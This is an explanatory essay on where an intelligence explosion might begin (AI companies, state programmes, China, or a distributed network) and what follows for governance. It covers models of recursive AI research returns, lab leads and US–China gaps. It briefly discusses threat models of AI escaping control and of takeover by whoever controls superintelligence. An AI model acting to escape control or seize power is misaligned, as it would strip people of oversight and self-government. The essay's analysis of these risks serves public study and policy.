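# Where the Singularity would begin: one place, one company or a military programme, and what that means for governance

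## What it means to ask where the Singularity would begin

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people drive change faster than people can predict or follow. In most accounts, it would start once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the work of AI researchers. They would build better AI systems, which would do the research faster, so each round would take less time than the last. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about whether it would begin in a few companies around San Francisco, in a military or other state programme, in China, or in so many places at once that the question has no good answer.

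In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could easily outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of mental work. Designing machines is mental work too, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good (1962) had earlier made a similar argument with a more everyday example. If engineers can build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, at which point Good expected science to advance explosively. The argument needs only one machine to start the process, and it doesn't specify who would own that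 machine or where it would be.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the term "Singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. A single laboratory could build a superhuman computer, but it could hardly build the network, because the users are part of what becomes intelligent. Vinge thought the Internet might become superhumanly intelligent before anything else did.

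He also thought that governments could not prevent the Singularity, even if all of them understood the danger and feared it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an advantage over competitors, "economic, military, even artistic", and that banning an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. If he was right, a national ban would only move the Singularity to another country.

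Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in nearly every field, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported the company's claim that its model GPT-6 Astra likely marks the start of AGI. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”* summarises, in Chinese, an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less specific. He said the model that most people would accept as AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

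This fits Vinge's expectation that the event triggering an intelligence explosion would surprise even the researchers who caused it, though it is not a claim that an explosion has started. If nobody can link the threshold to a particular model, it is also hard to link it to a particular place, at least until afterwards.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives a baseline for the speed of AI-driven progress. The compute (chip processing power) used to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends increase the number of AI "researchers" that the world could run about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If those rates hold up to and beyond the point where AI effort equals human effort, the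 paper projects a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The 25-fold figure extends present trends and excludes any acceleration from Good's loop. It also measures research effort rather than results, and the paper projects smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

### Five meanings of "where"

"Where" sounds like a request for a point on a map. For an AI project it can mean at least five things:

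- Who owns the project? A project is an organisation that builds the most capable AI under one command, whether it is a company, a state body or a consortium.
- Where do its staff work?
- Where do its chips stand? These need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and they can be a thousand miles from the people who use them.
- Whose law governs it? The company's home, the site of its machines and the countries where it sells may all have a claim.
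- Where do people first feel its effects?

The question can have several answers for OpenAI because its work is spread across different places. Its head office is in San Francisco, but it trained its model GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was trained at the same site on about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) over 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). Infobae estimates that the run cost between $500 million and $1 billion, based on an assumed hourly price for each processor. Nvidia designs the chips in California, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan.

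Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, according to the research group Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). The developer Crusoe built up the campus with Oracle on land owned by another firm, Lancium, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*.

The Abilene site is part of Stargate, a building programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate's first shareholders also included MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, according to Verdict's *OpenAI, Oracle to equip Texas data centre with Nvidia AI chips*. But Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes Stargate as now mostly an umbrella name for OpenAI's separate contracts, so SoftBank and MGX may not be owners of the site.

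The owner of a data centre does not always control the design of the computing system inside it. In Milam County, also in Texas, SoftBank's side builds and owns a data centre while OpenAI decides how to group and connect the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. A government that looked for the owner would find SoftBank's side, which has little say over that design.

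Legal authority is just as divided. California has authority over the head office, Texas over the site, the federal government over both, and Taiwan over the factories there. The effects would appear in other places too. Brockman says that about a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week, so if a much better model were released, the public would probably notice it in homes and offices across the country long before anyone noticed it in Abilene. If a company kept its best system for its own research, its own staff would feel the effects first.

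### Four rival answers

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* says the organisations capable of designing AI systems are "mainly national governments and private corporations". Three of the rival answers place the start of the Singularity in one of these organisations, and the fourth rejects that list of candidates.

Those who expect a cluster of companies to get there first mean OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and a few others, most of them in or near San Francisco. Their case is partly financial. OpenAI describes a flywheel in which more compute gives better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more compute. This loop works without any automated researcher, but it would leave the same companies with the biggest machines and the best models when research does become automatic. The spending required already excludes almost everyone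 else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next big training run to use 400,000 GPUs, which Infobae reckons would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. People who accept all this still disagree about whether the companies would advance together or one would break away. A breakaway would be a local explosion, meaning an intelligence explosion confined to one project that starts with a small share of the world's resources. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this idea in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It isn't clear which company leads even now, since Infobae notes that Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 beats Astra on several standard tests.

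Others expect a government to build the decisive system, or to take over the company that is about to build it. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) raises the possibility that governments will at some point take control in this way and keep the advances to themselves. Their motive would be the military advantage that Vinge describes. The strongest form of state control is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company, but a government can also achieve a good deal through a binding contract or an order. Stargate is privately financed, yet its backers have presented it as a public–private partnership with the Trump administration, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank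 expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). If Washington nationalised OpenAI, the company would change owner without its staff or chips having to move.

In American debate the rival state is nearly always China, while from Beijing's point of view it is the United States. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas told the crowd at a Stargate event in Abilene that America would beat China in the race for AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay also suggests that one country might lead, "perhaps the United States, or maybe China in later decades", especially if the research becomes a state enterprise. Vinge's remark about bans matters most here, because if one country holds back, it hands the lead to the other. People in both countries can use that argument to justify going faster. Answering "China" identifies a territory and a legal system but leaves open whether the project there would belong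 to a company, a ministry or the army.

The last answer is that the Singularity would begin in no single place. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence grows out of constant, rich contact with the world through senses and action. He reasoned that a system closed off from the world, like a brain kept alive in a vat, cannot become intelligent, let alone make itself superhuman. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge only as a distributed, self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. This is close to Vinge's waking network, though Vinge considered the network only one of several possible routes.

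Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend the idea of an intelligence explosion against older critics of AI, such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Their case does not assume that early AIs would be "geographically local" or easy to separate from a body, so objections to those assumptions don't refute it. They even cite Heylighen for the point that such objections are not objections to AI itself. This seems right as a defence of the explosion, but it doesn't show that the explosion would happen in one place.

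Heylighen's argument has a gap on the same point, because it is about isolated systems, and a project with one owner need not be isolated. OpenAI's models use web browsers and spreadsheets and take requests from a huge number of people, yet one company trains them. To rule out a local explosion, Heylighen would have to show either that this contact is too limited to support one, or that the resulting intelligence would belong to the whole network rather than to the company at its centre.

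The Center on Long-Term Risk essay reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of the body. It argues that AI will probably spread through society as it improves, because technology has nearly always advanced in small steps, and even in human evolution no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. The essay also allows that AI could emerge in many places at once without being public, with several governments each developing it in secret, as they have with other weapons.

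### Why the answer matters to governance

The same essay frames the dispute as a practical question of whether a few developers or society as a whole will control the outcome. If a few developers control it, anyone who wants to affect it has to reach them or the executives and generals above them. Ordinary political institutions have a much larger role if society controls it.

Where the Singularity begins determines who can see it coming. Epoch AI tracks construction at Abilene through satellite images, permit applications and company statements. By September 2026 it counted six of the eight buildings in operation, with 618 megawatts of power for computing. Any government could do the same for a site of that size. But the images show only how much compute is there, and only people inside can see whether the chips are being used to answer customers or to design their own successors. If the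 Singularity began in a Global Brain, there would be no single building to photograph.

Where the Singularity begins also affects who could stop it. At Abilene, OpenAI could halt a training run, Oracle could shut off the machines, and the US government could try to compel either of them. No other government has that kind of power over the site. This matters more if events move quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A government could easily spend those 20 minutes establishing whether it had jurisdiction over a data centre.

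Finally, where the Singularity begins affects who gains from it. The Forethought paper lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from AI escaping control, since a perfectly obedient system would still serve its owner. Life under that owner would depend greatly on whether it was a company's shareholders, an army or a foreign government. The paper proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply across several democratic countries before an intelligence explosion begins, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries.

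## Whether automated research favours one project or many

In the loop that Good described, AI systems take on research work such as writing code and running experiments. This work produces better software, meaning training methods and model designs that get more out of the same chips, which speeds up the next round of research.

For automated research to put one project far ahead, each round of improvements has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Otherwise the acceleration fades. The project also has to keep its improvements to itself, because if rivals can buy or copy them, the whole field speeds up together.

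### A model with fixed hardware

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips never changes. Let A be the level of the software, measured by how much research it can do on those chips, and let I be all the research effort spent so far. Two equations describe the loop:

A = I^r

dI/dt = A

In the first equation, r is the number of times the software doubles when accumulated effort doubles. The second equation holds because the software does the research, so effort accumulates as fast as the software can supply it.

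Differentiating the first equation gives dA/dt = r·I^(r−1)·dI/dt. Replacing dI/dt with A and dividing both sides by A leaves a growth rate of r·I^(r−1). Since I = A^(1/r), this is the same as

r·A^(1−1/r)

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. With r = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 26%. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows down, even though the research staff keeps improving. With r = 0.7, the exponent is about −0.43, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 26%.

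The table shows how these differences compound if the first doubling takes a year. In the last two columns, two projects follow the same path three months apart and share nothing.

| r | Time for ten doublings | Leader's software advantage at the start | Leader's software advantage after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 53 years | 21% | 9% |
| 1 | 10 years | 19% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 4.4 years | 17% | 117% |

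The follower stays three months behind, but how much better the leader's software is depends on r. This advantage shrinks until it no longer matters if r is below 1, and keeps growing if r is above 1. At r = 1.5, the leader's software is more than twice as good as the follower's after four years.

At r = 1.5, the formula also reaches infinity a little under five years after the start, which no real project could do. Some improvements have a ceiling, so r would have to fall eventually. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can double in efficiency only once.

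### What r is likely to be

This parameter, r, is central to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that assumes AI does all AI research. Nobody can measure r under that assumption yet, so estimates have to compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast human research effort grew. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) write that such estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) leave a substantial probability that r is above 1. But they consider the data weak and the models behind the estimates misspecified, and they think targeted experiments would settle more than further work on the same historical figures.

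Using a single r also assumes that only the total quantity of research effort matters. If that were true, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and splits the return into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

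An intelligence explosion needs a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need a human limit progress, however many AI workers there are. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, so each task gets a smaller share.

From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency. The efficiency return is the closer equivalent of r in the simple model. The 95% intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so either return could be below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs within their uncertainty. It occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% partly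 reflects uncertainty about that rate.

These simulations include only the compute that runs the AI researchers. The main objection to a loop that runs on software alone is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a hundredfold and the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

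In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so extra AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on existing chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and compute are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. They don't claim that their data are enough to choose between the models.

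Training compute raises a similar problem. Many past improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large models, so a project's new ideas might help less and less if it stopped enlarging its training runs. Cunningham and colleagues take this problem seriously but suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and that they might find other kinds if chips ran short.

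If compute does limit how fast AI can improve AI, a project can't use better automated researchers to get ahead of a rival that has many more chips. It would have to get more chips, which takes money and time.

### Yudkowsky's local explosion and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the idea of a local intelligence explosion in 2008. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated his side as a claim about the returns on reinvesting intelligence. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The doubling took this long only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor, the reaction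 would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Building chip factories is the slow part of the loop in AI. Yudkowsky expects the first AI with high enough returns to avoid this step at first, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on more machines. The model with fixed hardware describes only the software route.

Yudkowsky recognises that high returns alone don't make an intelligence explosion local. China grew faster than Australia, even though the more advanced country should pull further ahead if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. China could easily import what others had already worked out, whereas chimpanzees had no way to import the genetic improvements of early humans and fell further behind.

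AI projects would gain little from each other's progress if their systems were too different to exchange improvements and the leading projects published little. In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, there are only a few leading projects, and one of them starts an intelligence explosion with a basic algorithmic improvement that nobody else has. A lead of seven days could then grow into a gap that no rival can close. In his most global scenario, very many projects have similar systems, and each earns far more by selling an innovation than by keeping it secret. No part of this economy can have an intelligence explosion on its own, though the economy as a whole may grow very fast.

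He leans towards the local outcome, mainly because he expects returns large enough to outweigh everything else. In an example he considers too extreme, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, and no competitor finds it within those five seconds. But he took the global outcome more seriously after noticing that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. He also accepts that the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide between them.

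Hanson objects to the idea that a single project could invent superintelligence, comparing it to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" in his workshop and commanding the town to bow down before it. He regards intelligence as an average of ability over many mental tasks, and thinks a system that does well across the board probably needs thousands of good modules. Becoming a better innovator in general would mean improving a great many of them, which he considers too much for one small project. A team that improves a module usually sells access to it and uses the income to fund its next project. A project that keeps everything secret gives up that income, while better software speeds up everyone else's research too.

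He also drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, during which he never saw the choice among sensible overall designs make a huge difference. He argued that most progress in software comes only once hardware is cheap enough.

Later events have counted against parts of both positions. Yudkowsky's expectation of secrecy has held up. Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on how much the companies spend on running AI for their own research, and almost nothing published on how results from reinforcement learning scale. A single decisive algorithm looks less likely than it did, because software has improved at a fairly steady pace. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, an average of roughly 2.5-fold a year.

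Hanson's point about hardware looks stronger now than when he made it. The compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than most estimates of progress in algorithms. But he also thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which looks badly wrong. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the Anthropic model Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours. That was close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

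The cost of compute is a larger problem for Hanson's argument. He asked how a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else put together. But when one training run costs as much as Infobae estimates for Astra, a project's only competitors are the few organisations that can pay for a similar run. A leader might beat them because it started with more chips, without the lopsided growth that Hanson finds incredible.

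Trade also spreads less than his argument requires. AI companies sell access to their models but keep their training methods to themselves, so customers benefit from an improvement without learning how to make it. A rival can still use the leader's public model in its own research, which helps it keep up unless the leader reserves its best model for its own staff.

### AI services and the ecosystem argument

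In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered another alternative to the single self-improving machine. He expects general ability to come from a growing collection of AI services, each doing a limited job. Developing new services is one of those jobs, so the collection can improve itself without any one system rewriting its own code. He sees this process as research and development that involves fewer and fewer people.

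People who expect AGI to emerge from an ecosystem think improvements will come mostly from an economy of many developers, suppliers and users, and that any one participant's own research will contribute little by comparison. This view is close to Yudkowsky's global scenario, and it doesn't depend on Heylighen's claim that intelligence needs constant contact with the world.

Drexler's description of the work fits the AI companies of 2026 rather well. Their researchers give separate jobs to many AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, and people combine the results. But one company can own all those agents, so a collection of separate services may still have a single owner who decides what it works on and who else can use it.

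The ecosystem argument needs more than this, because it has to show that outsiders supply the improvements that matter. They do supply a great deal, including the chips and often the buildings. They also supply the revenue for the flywheel that OpenAI describes, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such loops already operate in AI companies. A company that needs this revenue can't cut itself off from the economy, as the most local scenario requires, but the customers' money pays for the company's own lead in chips.

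### How far the loop had closed by autumn 2026

Yudkowsky thinks the loop could start with a machine much less capable than Good's, since an AI could be very good at computer science but poor at, for example, charming people. AI's contribution to AI research is therefore the evidence to look for, and nearly all the information about it comes from the companies themselves.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company claims, based on its own measurements, to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did, but by mid-August the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher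 used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

These numbers measure activity, and an agent can work for hours without finding anything out. OpenAI also tracked whether agents succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

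OpenAI names compute as another limit, which may matter more as other obstacles disappear. In August, security restrictions cut the processors assigned to its Astra-class models by 59% in a week, but work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop, which suggests how valuable its chips already are.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the increase is probably more informative than the 26% figure itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier test of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while the Claude models of 2025 had only matched human researchers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own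 code*, Claude now writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the constraint.

The two companies use different measures, so nobody can tell from these figures whose loop is stronger. Still, both report rapid progress in the same few months, which would be surprising if the loop depended on a secret that only one of them had.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether feedback of this strength could sustain itself without more chips or people. Their test multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

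- The return to research plays the part of r. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms comes to about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score.
- The last number is the increase in research effort from one extra point on that index. Given the other two, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

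Cunningham and colleagues estimate the last number, the productivity gain per index point, from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when the researchers assume it gave no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The product is then a little under 0.6, so the loop adds to progress but would fade if chips and staff stopped growing. The researchers think the engineers very probably overstated the benefit, which would make the loop weaker. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

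This result depends heavily on the return to research. They assume threefold annual progress in algorithms, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. This doesn't prove that an explosion has begun, because research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

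Six weeks later, in late October, a paper by Tadepalli found the same quantity to be the largest source of uncertainty. Tadepalli's 49% is compatible with the finding that the loop is still too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually sustain itself if recent trends in capability and efficiency continued.

Any acceleration may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs. Skill at AI research could therefore grow much faster than the broader abilities that customers pay for. AI could start to drive its own improvement inside one company with little sign of it in the company's products.

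If AI can help with only some parts of research, an acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. If two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them free only halves the total. Progress would spurt and then stall until AI could help with the other process too. The leader would stall first, and its rivals could gain on it while they were still making the easier improvements.

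## How long a leading project stays ahead

A leading project that stalls is at little risk of being overtaken unless its rivals are close behind. In 2026 the nearest rivals were weeks or months behind. Whether a lead that short matters depends on how fast the leader is improving.

Suppose that the leader's capability doubles every D months, and that a follower reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader completes L/D doublings in that time, so it is ahead by a factor of

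2^(L/D)

The table gives this factor for three lags.

| Leader's doubling time | Follower seven weeks behind | Follower four months behind | Follower eight months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 6 months | 1.20 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 3 months | 1.45 | 2.52 | 6.35 |
| 1 month | 3.05 | 16 | 256 |

The same lead could matter little now but become decisive during an intelligence explosion, when capability would double faster. If capability doubles once a year, a four-month lead makes the leader 26% more capable, and a rival can often make up for that with a lower price. With monthly doubling, the leader would be 16 times as capable. If capability means research output, the leader would then do as much research in one week as the follower does in 16.

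How long a lead lasts depends on whether the follower later speeds up as the leader did. Suppose two projects each double their capability once a year, and one is four months behind the other. The leader then automates its research, and its doubling time falls to one month. Four months later, it is 16 times as capable as the follower. If the follower then automates its own research and speeds up as much, it reaches the level the leader had at that point in another four months. If it lacks the chips or the knowledge to do so and keeps doubling once a year, it needs four years.

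The formula works for things that can double, such as research output or the number of AI workers a company can run, but not for most test scores, because a model with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as capable. Test scores are therefore a better measure of how many months behind a follower is than of how large the gap in capability is. The number of points gained per month also varies. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, so the same lag now corresponds to nearly twice as many points.

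### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, as The Decoder reported from Epoch's data.

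Seven weeks is probably less time than a rival would need to copy the leader's work. The leading companies train their models in parallel, and the order in which they release them depends partly on chance. A company that loses first place may have a better model almost ready. But by this count, no company has recently had an advantage large enough to survive its rivals' next releases.

Scores from the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, are just as close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Anthropic at 1,503 points in March 2026, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. On the Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, a 22-point difference means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. But someone who wants help with an email may not notice that one model is much better at AI research.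 Stanford HAI also cites evidence that companies can raise their scores by adapting to the platform.

Another way to measure a lead is by how long the same capability takes to become publicly available. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in an earlier edition covering January 2023 to October 2025.

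The test for "significantly better" favours the follower, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test data. If it must have the higher score outright, the gap grows to six months. The average difference of eight index points also suggests a gap of about six months, since the frontier has gained roughly 15 points a year. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best. Both would make the real gap larger.

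### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons overlap. Epoch AI has tracked the national gap since 2023. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have also measured it. AISI's results appear in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The newest estimate comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026.

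| Estimate | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, reported by NDTV | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

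The estimates roughly agree on the size of the gap but not on how it is changing. CAISI thinks it is widening. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of the time, but CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder warns in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis's independent index shows a fairly steady gap. AISI's figures show the gap narrowing, but only for cyber tasks, which may not be typical. Zhipu says its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), while Tom's Hardware names cybersecurity as an area where recent Chinese models fall short.

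Some reports describe a much smaller gap because they use percentages instead of months. Stanford HAI considers the gap "effectively closed", since the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

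Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* has a similar problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of tests, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. If these scores are out of 100, DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's. Comparing lost marks is a better guide to the difference when both models are near the top of a test.

Rankings are even less stable. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released several better models. In late November the best Chinese model had 47 points on that index and the best American one had 65, although some of that gap came from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method.

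The best estimate of the lag in general ability in late 2026 seems to be six to eight months, though it may be shorter for particular skills. Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could grow to nine months.

Each estimate in the table gives the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A government worried about an intelligence explosion needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two numbers are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, and Epoch AI found no Chinese model that had surpassed it by December, so the wait was already at least eight months.

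Shen reports in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?* that Zhipu's founder expected a Chinese model to match Claude Fable 5 by the end of 2026, while Elon Musk thought early 2027 more likely. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so the forecasts imply a lag of between six and ten months.

### How followers catch up

Followers can learn from what the leader publishes, but the leading American companies now publish little about their training methods. Much of the useful published material comes from followers. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and described the reinforcement learning method used to train it, so the leaders could use its ideas too.

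A follower can also make the same discovery independently. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without publishing the full method. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and by February 2025 R1 was only five Arena points behind o1. This is the closest recent parallel to the case Yudkowsky describes, in which one project has a basic algorithmic improvement that nobody else has, and the advantage lasted a few months. DeepSeek had a hint, because OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning worked for this purpose. A project that kept its discovery secret wouldn't give its rivals that hint.

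Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has since overtaken OpenAI on several measures. Meta, whose Arena scores had been flat since early 2025, hired researchers from its rivals that summer for a new laboratory. By September 2026 it had a model ahead of Kimi K3 in the Artificial Analysis ranking, though Meta's money and chips must have helped too.

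Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, lets a follower learn from a rival's product without seeing its code. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from US models, according to The Korea Times. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* also attributes that progress to other causes, mainly how quickly Chinese companies release what they have.

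Better defences against distillation may soon show how much China's progress depends on it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its protection in October, and that American companies now hide their models' reasoning steps, which are valuable training material. If China relies heavily on distillation, its lag should grow over the following months. Even without such defences, a follower can only distil models it can access, which excludes any system the leader keeps for its own staff.

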